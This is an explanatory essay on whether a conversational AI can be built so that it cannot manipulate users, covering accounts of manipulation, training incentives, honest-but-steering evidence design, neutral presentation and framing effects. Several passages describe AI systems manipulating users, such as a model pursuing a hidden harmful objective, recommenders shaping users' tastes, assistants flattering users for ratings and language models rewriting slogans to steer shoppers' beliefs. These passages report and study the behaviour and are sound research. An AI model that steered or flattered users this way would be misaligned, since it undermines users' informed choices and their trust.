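# Can a conversational system be built so that it cannot influence its users?

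## What it means for a system to influence or manipulate its users

Conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Many people now ask them for advice about money, health and personal decisions, and critics worry that such a system could steer its users without their noticing. Some designers and companies reply that their system cannot manipulate anyone, or cannot do so in some particular way, because of how they built it. Whether this can be true depends on what "manipulate" means, and people use the word for quite different things.

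Suppose a woman of 58 asks an assistant which of two pension plans she should take. Plan A pays a fixed £900 a month for life. Plan B stays invested and will probably pay about £1,100, with a one in ten chance of paying less than £700. Even if nobody else gains from her choice, the assistant has to put one plan first and describe the risk in plan B, either as a one in ten chance of getting less than £700 or as a nine in ten chance of getting at least that. It also has to decide whether to mention inflation, which would reduce the value of plan A's fixed payment, and whether to recommend a plan. Even if it only prints a table, one plan has to come first, and without a recommendation she may assume that the plans are about equally good.

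### Influence and its baseline

*Influence* is any difference that a system's output makes to what a user believes, wants or does, compared with a stated *baseline*, which is what the user would have seen or done otherwise. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in similar circumstances choose plan A after reading the provider's leaflet, 60 after talking to the assistant, and 60 after seeing a human adviser. The assistant led ten more people in every hundred to choose plan A than the leaflet did, but it made no net difference compared with the adviser. Both results are true, so a company could advertise either one.

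Choosing a baseline is hard. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reject the simplest candidate, the user's state of mind before using the system, because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as the new beliefs someone forms by reading the news. A better candidate is the "natural shift", how the person would have changed without the system, but "without the system" is ambiguous. For a recommender, the software that picks which posts or videos a person sees, it could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all.

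American regulators now face the same problem with language models. In July 2026 the consumer-protection agency FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. That wording suggests that a model has some original output for a law to alter. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that no "unaltered" baseline exists, because every model reflects subjective design choices at every stage. The EFF seems right about this, whatever one thinks of the state laws. Since nobody can find a baseline by looking inside the model, anyone who makes a claim about influence has to choose one and say which.

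The order, wording and recommendation in the pension answer are all part of its *choice architecture*, the way options are presented to a person. This includes any default, the option that takes effect if she does nothing. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudging" famous. According to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), they hold that people who design the settings in which others choose can't avoid influencing the choice.

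Some defenders of nudges go further and argue that, since some arrangement is unavoidable, deliberately picking one is not manipulative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contains a good reply. Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a packed subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out through the closing doors. Likewise, the assistant must put one plan first, but that doesn't entitle a company to have it favor whichever plan pays the company a commission.

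Influence is a broad category, and only some of it is objectionable. Susser and colleagues use *persuasion* to mean offering reasons that a person can evaluate. *Coercion* means narrowing a person's options until only one is rational. An objectionable kind of influence that is neither of these is usually called *manipulation*, but there is no agreement on what else defines it.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

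Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. To manipulate someone is to intentionally and covertly influence their decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. For example, a company manipulates a customer if it lists plan A first because customers tend to take the first plan they see, and the customer doesn't know this.

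A tester who adopts this account must find out what users notice, which means studying people more than software. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of these people used an interface that named the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs still moved towards the model's objective, but 78% less than the beliefs of people without the interface. Much of the model's influence seems to have depended on users being unaware of its tactics and incentives. However, the interface also explained what harm the incentives could do, so awareness alone may not account for the whole reduction.

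That remainder matters to the main rival account. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects cases of influence that is not hidden but still looks manipulative. In one, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels even though the guilt trip is obvious. In another, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She understands exactly why, but still starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

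Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the target's awareness rather than the manipulator's conduct. If the target has to be unaware, then a car salesman isn't manipulating a buyer who sees through his pitch, and the natural policy would be to educate buyers and leave salesmen alone. This objection is weaker than Klenk makes it, because Susser and colleagues already treat the attempt to hide as central and say only that the manipulator hasn't *succeeded* when the target notices. The baby advertisements are a harder case for them, because the woman could explain the whole mechanism.

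On Klenk's own account, manipulation is influence that is careless about reasons. It has two conditions:

- The manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk later renamed the attitude "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators are not lazy. By this account, parents of small children and well-meaning choice architects often manipulate. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

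The tester has to study how the system came to select an answer, and whether it would have selected the same words even if they had shown the user nothing relevant to her decision. Suppose developers train the pension assistant on customers' ratings. If a warm answer and an informative answer earn the same rating, the training reinforces both equally, which is evidence of carelessness in Klenk's sense. Whether a program can "aim" at anything is a further question, but the company that chose to train on ratings can.

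Noggle's survey sorts most other accounts of manipulation into three families. One holds that manipulation *bypasses reason*, and the hidden-influence account is a version of it. Read literally, this view covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but very little of what people complain about. If any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, the view covers even dressing well for a job interview. A tester would want evidence that an effect didn't depend on the user's deliberation, for example that customers more often chose whichever plan came first, yet explained their choice entirely by the plan's merits.

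Other philosophers treat manipulation as *trickery*, which leads someone into a faulty state of mind. The fault may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. The tester compares the user's state of mind afterwards with what it ought to be. False beliefs are fairly easy to score, but it takes judgement to decide whether an emotion fits the situation, such as how worried a woman of 58 should be about inflation.

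The third family is *pressure* that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, sulking or emotional blackmail. A tester can mostly identify it from the transcript. An assistant that returns to plan A every time she declines it, or tells her she would be letting her family down, applies pressure whether or not she gives in.

Each family of accounts misses clear cases that another catches. For example, trickery accounts miss nagging that deceives no one, and pressure accounts miss lies told without any pressure. Noggle has proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, while Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen hold that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture the concept. This disagreement may not matter much in everyday moral discussion, but it matters to someone certifying a product, because an assistant could pass every check for pressure and still fail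 badly on trickery. A promise of "no manipulation" is therefore indefinite unless the account is specified.

### Four axes for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues approach the problem from machine learning. They describe four axes on which definitions differ and ways to measure each, but do not settle on one definition.

| Axis | Question | What a tester would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
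| Incentive | Would changing the user raise the system's reward in training? | Whether the training set-up contains a route from output, through the user, to reward | It is often unclear how to draw the map of causes |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it plans for its effect on the user? | Whether its behaviour adapts when its outputs affect users differently | Researchers have no agreed measure or threshold |
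| Covertness | How unaware is the user of the attempt to change her? | What users report, or how well they understand the system | Users may be wrong, and asking can itself prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | Would the user have been better off without the system's action? | Outcomes, compared with a baseline | Someone must judge which changes are bad |

Most of the technical proposals depend on the idea of an incentive. Developers train many systems by adjusting them to earn a higher score, called the reward. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something, such as a user's tastes, if changing it is a way to raise the reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks over many months has this incentive over a user's tastes, because it can more easily choose things she will click if her tastes become more predictable.

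A system with an incentive of this kind will not necessarily manipulate its users, because it may never learn that changing them increases its reward. Manipulation can also occur without such an incentive. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including novels with manipulative characters, and can reproduce those tactics even when they are not rewarded for influencing users. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. Work on incentives is therefore worthwhile, but removing them may not be enough to prevent manipulation.

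Influence can be covert in several ways. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), written while European legislators were drafting their ban on manipulative techniques, adopts a definition under which a person may be unaware of the attempt to influence her, of how the influence works, or of its effect on her judgement. Each needs a separate check. The pension customer may know that the company wants to sell her plan A but not that the order of the plans affects what people choose. Or she may know both and wrongly believe that the order doesn't affect her own choice.

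Because harm is hard to define, some researchers would leave it out of the definition of manipulation and count all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues argue against this because almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would be useless if it didn't try to influence the student.

### What an architectural guarantee is

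The claim that a system *cannot* manipulate its users is stronger than the claim that it doesn't. An *architectural guarantee* is a property that follows from how developers built or trained a system. The pension company might tell its customers that it has instructed the assistant never to pressure anyone, but language models sometimes break rules. It might say that testers read a thousand conversations and found no pressure, but that behaviour may not last through the next thousand conversations or the next update. The company would be offering an architectural guarantee if it said that the program that writes the answers has no connection, direct or indirect, to its file of sales commissions. As long as that stays true, the figures in the file cannot alter an answer, whatever the model has learnt.

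The last statement is the strongest and the narrowest. It does not cover any tendency to favor plan A that the model learned from its training text.

Much of the published testing concerns how systems tend to behave. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers separately measured whether a model changed people's minds (efficacy) and how often it tried manipulative tactics (propensity), and they included a comparison group without AI. The models used such tactics most when explicitly told to. These results don't establish a limit on what a model could do in other conditions. Consumer Reports also focuses on behavior in its principles for AI products, where it recommends that companies disclose how they test for sycophancy (telling users what they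 want to hear) and whether they watch for manipulation after release.

### Three claims behind "cannot manipulate"

People who say that a system cannot manipulate its users may have any of these claims in mind:

- **No effect.** The system makes no difference to what its users believe, want or do.
- **No incentive.** Nothing in its training rewards the system for changing its users.
- **No outside steering.** No other party, such as an advertiser, can use the system to move its users.

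Nobody seems to claim that a conversational system can have no effect at all on its users. The nearest thing is a proposal, defended in *Is arc-neutrality coherent*, for a companion system that listens to people and reflects back what they say. The system is meant to encode no preferred emotional outcome for its user, not even healing. But its designer concedes that any reply selects something to reflect and that this selection gives direction, and claims only that these small pushes need not add up over time. The designer also makes an exception for users at risk of suicide, and admits that a structural constraint with an exception is "a policy".

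The claim that a system has no incentive to influence its users comes mainly from researchers. Carroll and colleagues describe ways to remove a system's incentives to influence people, or to make its training ignore those incentives. The Scientist AI proposal and older "oracle" designs, which would confine a system to answering questions, rest on related ideas. Companies are more likely to claim that no outsider steers the system. OpenAI, for example, tells ChatGPT's users that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers.

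If a system had no effect on anyone, the other two claims would follow, because it could not earn reward by changing its users and an advertiser could not influence them through it. But neither of those claims guarantees the others. A weather model trained only for accuracy has no incentive to change anybody, yet its forecasts still affect whether thousands of people carry an umbrella. Outsiders can also influence users through a system that has no incentive to do so itself. If the pension assistant is rewarded only for accurate answers but reads the web to find them, a provider can sway customers by filling the web with praise for plan A. And an assistant that no advertiser can influence may still learn to flatter its users because they rate flattering answers more highly.

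## Why a useful and truthful answer still changes decisions

A conversational system that had no effect on its users' decisions would not help them make those decisions. A short proof from decision theory makes this exact, and a worked example shows how much a designer would give up by aiming for no effect. Requiring the system to be truthful doesn't remove its influence, because a system that never lies can still choose which truths to look for and how to present them.

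### What a message is worth

A man needs an operation and can have it at clinic A or clinic B, one of which is better for his condition. Based on what he knows, there is a 60% chance that A is better. Choosing the better clinic is worth 1 to him and choosing the other is worth 0. Without advice he picks A, and his expected payoff is 0.60.

Suppose he first asks an assistant that names the better clinic 80% of the time, whichever clinic that is. In 100 such cases, A is better in 60 and B in 40. The assistant names B in 32 of the 40 cases where B is better and, mistakenly, in 12 of the 60 where A is better. B is therefore better in 73% of the 44 cases where the assistant names it, so he switches to B. When the assistant names A, the chance that A is better rises to 86%, so he stays with A. He ends up at the better clinic in 80 cases out of 100, so his expected payoff is now 0.80.

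The whole gain comes from the 44 cases in which he switches. He moves to the better clinic in 32 of them and to the worse one in 12, a net gain of 20. In the other 56 cases he may feel more confident, but he does what he would have done anyway, so his payoff is the same.

Now suppose that the assistant is right only 55% of the time. It names B in 49 cases, but A is the better clinic in 27 of those. A sensible person would therefore choose A whatever the assistant told him, and his expected payoff would stay at 0.60. He can already be right 60% of the time on his own, so an assistant of this kind has to be right more often than that for its advice to be useful to him.

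The general argument takes two lines. Let u(a, s) be the payoff from action a when the facts are s. Let a₀ be what the user does without a message and a(m) what he does after message m. His expected payoff with the message is

Σₘ P(m) · E[u(a(m), s) | m].

If the user does the same thing after every message, then a(m) is always a₀, and the sum equals E[u(a₀, s)], his expected payoff without any message. So a message that never changes what he does cannot make him better or worse off on average. This holds whether or not he is rational, but it requires counting everything he does later, because an explanation of side effects may not change his choice today but may change when he next calls a doctor.

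The argument's one real limit is that it values a message only for the actions it leads to, while people also want answers for comfort or understanding. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) points to a branch of behavioural economics that models people who care about their beliefs for their own sake. A patient who has already booked his operation may greatly value knowing what the surgeon will do, even if he does nothing differently. A system that gave only such answers could perhaps claim not to affect decisions. But it would still influence its users by changing what they believe, and it would have to turn away anyone who asked which clinic to pick.

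The number of decisions an assistant changes is also easy to overlook, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that half of its users lean towards A, like this man, and the other half have a different condition and lean just as strongly towards B. The 80% accurate assistant changes 44% of the decisions in each group, but each clinic still gets half of the patients. A company could truthfully report that its assistant had not shifted any business between the clinics, although the assistant had changed nearly half of its users' decisions.

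### Steering without lying

Changing decisions may be fine if the system does it only by telling the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out what a self-interested but strictly honest party can achieve. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge only wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation, so he can neither lie nor hide a result. But he decides what to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

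If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. He does better with a test that all 30 guilty defendants fail, along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that a defendant who fails is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts. (If she needed slightly better than even odds, a test that 29 innocent defendants failed would do almost as well.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty, and knows exactly why the prosecutor chose this test.

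The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, because it is 50% for the 60 defendants who fail and zero for the 40 who pass. Honest evidence can never shift a rational person's average belief, but whoever designs the investigation can maximize the number of cases in which the judge is just confident enough to convict. An auditor who checked that every statement was true and that the judge's beliefs were right on average would find nothing wrong.

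The judge gains nothing from the test either. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's test, she acquits 40 people, all correctly, and convicts 60, of whom 30 are guilty, so she is again right in 70 cases.

The same thing can happen with the clinics. Suppose clinic B pays the assistant's operator for each patient, and the operator has the assistant check whether B meets a certain safety standard and report the result truthfully. B always meets the standard when it is the better clinic, and also meets it in two thirds of the cases where A is better. So B meets the standard in 80 cases out of 100, and is the better clinic in half of them. If even odds are enough for users to choose B, as they are for the judge to convict, 80% of users go there.

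| What the user hears | Share who go to clinic B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.60 |
| Advice that is right 55% of the time | 0% | 0.60 |
| Advice that is right 80% of the time | 44% | 0.80 |
| Advice that is always right | 40% | 1.00 |
| A true report on a standard chosen to favour B | 80% | 0.60 |

The perfect adviser changes fewer decisions than the one that is right 80% of the time, and the report chosen to favour B changes the most but does no good. So although a message has to change some decisions to improve them, the number it changes is a poor measure of how much it helps.

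It is uncertain how far this applies to real assistants. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed his test, while users seldom know what an assistant looked up or what it could have looked up instead. That probably makes them easier to steer. If a user took any pass as proof that B was better, the operator could get him to choose B every time by checking a standard that B always meets. On the other hand, the prosecutor has a goal and can predict the judge, while an assistant with no stake in the outcome has no reason to choose its searches this way. It still has to choose what to search for, though, and different choices can be equally honest, just as the prosecutor would have been equally honest with a conviction rate of zero, 30% or 60%.

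The conditions for this kind of steering are also ordinary. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain whenever the receiver would not otherwise do what the sender wants and a slight change in her beliefs would not change her choice. If the operator wants the man with the 60% belief in clinic A to choose B, he meets both conditions, because he would otherwise choose A and would still choose it at 58%.

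### Adding the choice of words

In the prosecutor's example, only the evidence matters, not how he words his report. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, extend the model to include wording. The sender first chooses a framing, which is a message that stays the same whatever the facts are. In their running example, it is a clothing brand's slogan for a whole line of products. The framing gives the receiver a starting belief, not necessarily through a rational process, and the sender can't control which belief a given framing produces. As in the prosecutor's example, the sender then provides evidence according to a rule fixed in advance (for the brand, which products it discounts), and the receiver updates from his starting belief and does what seems best.

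Dütting and colleagues return to the prosecutor example to show how much framing can do. This time 33% of defendants are guilty, and all of the guilty and half of the innocent fail a test. (The printed example swaps the guilty and the innocent, but its figures only work this way.) A failed test raises the judge's belief in guilt to 49.6%, just below the 50% she needs to convict, so she acquits everybody. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises her starting belief from 33% to 33⅓%, a failed test brings her to exactly 50%, and she convicts about 66% of defendants.

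This example makes framing look more powerful than it is. The old test fell just short of the judge's threshold, so almost any change in its favor would have led her to convict. If the prosecutor could have redesigned the test so that slightly fewer innocent people failed it, he could have got 66% convictions without framing, and framing would then have added only half a percentage point. Dütting and colleagues prove a similar general result. When the rule for providing evidence is fixed, the sender's success typically jumps at certain beliefs, but when the sender can also adjust the rule, the best achievable result changes smoothly. Real users also start from many different beliefs, so a tiny shift would change the decisions of only those who were already close to switching. The example proves that a small framing effect can change many decisions, but it gives no reason to expect that it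 usually will.

A sender also needs to know what effect each framing will have. Dütting and colleagues tested whether language models could predict this, using the slogan and product description for the outdoor brand Patagonia's outerwear. They asked two models how likely a fashion-conscious shopper would be to see the products as stylish or merely functional, and as durable or not. They then asked 55 people to make the same judgment by comparing the possible descriptions two at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came very close to the people's combined estimate, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the descriptions in the same order.

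Both models then rewrote the text repeatedly for a fictional brand, using a score that combined the brand's predicted gain with a rating for accuracy. Both found versions that scored higher than the original. However, the predicted gains came from GPT-5.2's estimates of what shoppers would believe, not from actual purchases. The experiment shows that software can carry out this kind of search and that checking for accuracy doesn't prevent it, but it doesn't show that the new slogans would sell more coats.

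### What a neutral presentation would need

A designer might accept that the facts will change decisions and promise only that the *presentation* won't. This asks for much less than no effect, and it can be stated exactly. Let k be the content of an answer, and let f and g be any two ways of presenting it, which may differ in wording, order or default. Let P(a | k, f) be the probability that a user chooses option a after seeing content k presented in way f. Presentation makes no difference if

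P(a | k, f) = P(a | k, g)

for every option a and every pair of presentations f and g. If this holds, the designer can use any presentation and call it neutral.

Experiments on wording, order and defaults have found many cases in which this condition fails. Suppose that 60% of users choose clinic A when the assistant lists it first, and 50% choose it when clinic B is first. The condition fails here, but we cannot tell from these figures which order is neutral. As with the pension leaflet and the human adviser, that depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average of the two orders, 55%, neither order is neutral. If it is what the same people would choose after an hour with a good doctor, it might be 40% or 70%, and both orders could be far from it.

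Shuffling the order for each user stops the company from using it to favour either clinic, but the order still influences individual users. Over many users, clinic A gets 55%, the average of its results under the two orders. Each user still sees only one order, and some would have chosen differently if they had seen the other.

The condition is also harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to decide which presentations have the same content. "Nine in ten patients recover" and "one in ten patients does not recover" clearly do, because they are logically equivalent. A plain list of clinics and the same list with "recommended" beside one of them are a less clear case. If whoever makes the recommendation knows something about the clinics, the word adds information and should count as content; otherwise it is only presentation. A tester who decides this only after seeing the results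 could explain away any difference in them as a difference in content.

Equal percentages can also hide influence. If listing A first moves one user in ten towards A and a different one in ten away from it, the totals stay the same and the condition holds, even though the order has changed a fifth of the decisions. Comparing whole groups of users won't reveal this, and testers can't observe the same user making the decision for the first time under both orders. They can look for such effects by comparing results within subgroups, such as older or younger patients. A single pair of presentations with different results is enough to refute a claim of neutrality, but successful tests can't prove one because they can't cover every possible wording.

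### The inevitability argument

Thaler and Sunstein have for years defended nudging on the grounds that whoever arranges the options can't avoid influencing the choice. They conclude that it makes no sense to object to such influence in itself, and that the person in charge should pick the arrangement that leaves people best off by their own standards. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, calls this arguably their most important argument.

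In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein call the anti-nudge position a "literal non-starter", as Hansen and Jespersen note in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013). In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016), Sunstein gives the example of television channels. People are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, even when switching takes almost no effort.

Sunstein writes that public officials can still aim to be neutral between religions or political views, even though they can't avoid presenting choices in some way. He also accepts, in Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), that particular nudges can be wrong, such as a rule that would count voters as supporting the incumbent unless they said otherwise.

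Critics mostly accept that some influence is inevitable, but they don't think this makes deliberate influence as acceptable as accidental influence. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), agree that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they hold that calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if an accidental arrangement would have influenced people just as strongly. Likewise, they argue that an honest speaker may persuade someone because of her soft smile, but her aim is still very different from that of a speaker who sets out to exploit the listener's inattention.

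In a passage that Grill quotes, another philosopher, Till Grüne-Yanoff, calls government nudges manipulative partly because the government *intends* to affect people's choices. For a similar reason, Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, use the word "nudge" only for interventions that have an aim, so an unplanned canteen layout influences people without nudging them. Hansen and Jespersen ridicule the idea that intentional influence is excusable because some influence is inevitable. They write that the same reasoning would justify killing someone because everyone has to die eventually. Noggle's example of a crowded subway car makes the point more fairly, because passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, whereas people can avoid killing.

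Grill takes a position in between. He concedes that a designer can usually avoid *intended* nudging, for instance by choosing a park layout only for its cost and beauty. But he denies that the result is neutral just because nobody intended its effects. If someone could improve a layout at no cost, leaving it alone needs as much justification as changing it. He also doesn't think that intending to influence people is wrong in itself. Someone who puts up a warning sign at a power station may well pick the design that makes people most careful, which harms nobody.

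### Carolyn and Naïve Bill

*The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) defends a narrower version of the inevitability argument, which depends on what the person in charge knows. In its example, Carolyn runs a school cafeteria and can predict fairly well what her customers will choose under every available layout, including the one she would get by doing nothing. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she replies that she had to have some layout and knew what each of them would do. She therefore couldn't avoid having control over the effects. Naïve Bill understands the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, the customer has a fair complaint, because Bill could have chosen a layout without knowing where it would steer anyone.

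Ivanković and Moles add a third manager to show that it doesn't matter whether anyone has changed the layout. After Carolyn loses her job because of a protest, staff who know nothing about behaviour happen to set up nearly the same arrangement. James, an expert like Carolyn, then takes over, sees what effect the layout will have and leaves it as it is. The customer's complaint against James is no better or worse than his complaint against Carolyn.

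Carolyn needs only a good record of predicting which foods a layout will promote among her customers as a group. She may make occasional mistakes, and she can't say what any particular customer will eat. Ivanković and Moles think their case is strongest when people create an arrangement from scratch, because then there is no existing arrangement to leave alone. They say Carolyn doesn't need to apologise for arranging the food with its effects in mind, but she must still answer for the arrangement she picked. If she chose it to sell the most profitable desserts, customers can object.

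The case of James is convincing about acting and leaving things alone. Ivanković and Moles are less convincing when they argue that it matters little whether an expert intends an effect or merely foresees it. Carolyn might put the desserts last because this shortens the queue, knowing that it will also reduce dessert sales. If she would have done the same whatever the effect on sales, it is hard to see how she has imposed her will on anyone's choice of food. Ivanković and Moles cite Joshua Knobe's experiments, in which people tended to treat merely foreseen harm as intended. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, Knobe's subjects usually did not treat foreseen benefits this way, so his results are little help in defending nudges that benefit people.

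### Does the argument apply to a system that predicts its users?

Ivanković and Moles mention AI only in a footnote, where they suggest that it might one day eliminate the role of choice architect. A conversational system seems more likely to take on that role. Readers can only infer whether their argument would then apply to the system, and the argument seems to apply to some features of an answer better than to others.

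It fits the order of the options well. An assistant writes each answer from scratch, so there is no existing layout to leave alone. Two clinics can be listed in only two orders, and a company with many users can easily measure the effect of each. Once it has, it is in Carolyn's position. It knows which clinic gains from coming first, so it can't escape responsibility by saying that it merely lists them.

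Free wording is different because a 200-word answer has far more possible versions than anyone could test. Carolyn can predict the effects of all her options. Ivanković and Moles also discuss Bridget, who can predict the effects of several techniques but not the rest, and they conclude that the inevitability argument doesn't cover her. For most of its wording, a company is more like Bridget. GPT-5.2's success with the Patagonia text is some evidence that models can predict the effects of wording, but it concerned a single text, and beliefs rather than purchases. If models get better at this, companies will become more like Carolyn for wording too.

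It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. A language model might accurately estimate the effect of a sentence when asked, yet not use that ability when it writes the sentence. This may not matter for the company's responsibility. Ivanković and Moles allow that a senior official can be in Carolyn's position without being an expert, as long as she has experts she can consult and instruct. A company that can easily ask a model to predict the effects of its answers seems much like that official. If so, the company is responsible for those effects, whether or not a program can intend anything.

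Carolyn can predict how the crowd will react, but not how the man complaining at her counter will. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations may be able to predict that particular user's reactions. That would give the company more control over the effects, so the inevitability argument would fit better. It would also be more worrying, because everyone who visits the cafeteria can see the same shelves, whereas an assistant could privately give each person the wording most likely to sway them.

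Ivanković and Moles concede that people can sometimes escape inevitability, either by keeping experts from arranging the options or by arranging them at random. They find both mostly impractical in cafeterias and doctors' surgeries. Both are easier in software, because a program can shuffle the order of two clinics in every conversation, and developers can try to keep predictions of the user's reaction out of the process that selects the words.

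Even so, neither measure fully avoids the problem. A random choice among all possible wordings would sometimes produce a misleading one, so somebody would have to rule those out, which requires judging how wordings affect people. A company that chooses not to know these effects also has to justify that choice. If a certain phrase leads patients to refuse an operation that they would have wanted on reflection, the company has not obviously treated them better by declining to find out. And although both measures take away the company's control over how its answers sway people, the answers still sway them. For example, the man who asks about the two clinics will still read one name before the other.

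## How wording changes choices when the facts stay the same

The man choosing between two clinics will probably also want to know how dangerous the operation is. If 30 in every 100 patients die, an assistant can tell him that 30 die or that 70 survive. Both statements are true, and each implies the other. Psychologists call it a *framing effect* when a change in wording like this changes what people choose. They have studied such effects for over forty years, and researchers have recently begun to look for them in conversations with chatbots.

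### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another 155 read them described as deaths.

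| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | A one in three chance of saving all 600, otherwise nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | A one in three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 (78%) |

The two rows describe the same programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die. Yet the share of students who chose the sure programme fell from 72% to 22%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

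More than 40 later studies have found the effect with versions of this problem, so there is little doubt that it exists, but most framing effects are probably smaller. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgments. When each wording was shown to different people, the average effect was half a standard deviation, which is about the same as 60% of people choosing an option under one wording and 40% under the other. The original disease result was between 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations on the same scale, though the comparison is rough because moral judgments are a different task. McDonald et al. also found evidence of publication bias (studies that find no effect are less likely to be published), so the average of 0.5 may be too high. A designer should expect wording to affect choices, but not always to reverse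 a large majority.

### Loss aversion and the shape of value

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with their *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can determine which point they use. Students who read about lives saved start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while those who read about deaths start from zero and see each death as a loss. Each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before.

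This is enough to reverse the choice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of saving n people is the square root of n. Saving 200 people for sure is then worth about 14.1, while a one in three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2. The sure programme wins. If the pain of losing n people also follows the square root, 400 certain deaths cost 20, but a two in three chance of 600 deaths costs only 16.3. Now the gamble wins. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the example works without this.)

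*Loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, is part of prospect theory but doesn't cause the reversal here, though people often say it does. If every loss hurts twice as much, the two figures become 40 and 32.7, and the gamble still seems less bad. Loss aversion matters more when the wording determines which side of a comparison looks like a loss. An assistant could tell the pension customer that plan B will probably pay £200 a month more than plan A, or that plan A will probably pay £200 a month less than plan B. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, the difference will seem larger to her when she hears it as a disadvantage of plan A.

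### What a listener learns from the choice of words

On this first explanation, framing effects are mistakes, because people's preferences depend on an arbitrary description. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that they aren't necessarily mistakes, because two sentences can be logically equivalent without being *information equivalent*. Sentences are information equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Otherwise, someone who responds to the wording may be responding sensibly to what the speaker's choice of words reveals.

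Suppose the patient doesn't know whether 70 survivors in 100 is good or bad for this kind of operation, and thinks the two equally likely. He has learned from experience that doctors mention how many patients survive, rather than how many die, 80% of the time when the rate is good but only 40% of the time when it is bad. If his doctor tells him that 70 survive, the chance that this is a good rate rises from 50% to 67%. If she tells him that 30 die, it falls to 25%. He can reasonably feel more confident after hearing the first sentence, although both describe the same survival rate.

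In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in a sentence that sounds fair. They gave 597 American adults a short report on research that had found girls and boys equally good at maths. Half read that girls did as well as boys, and the others read that boys did as well as girls. Readers then had to choose which were naturally more skilled. The first wording led more people to pick boys. Among the 29% who didn't later cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% picked boys after the first wording and 35% after the second. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

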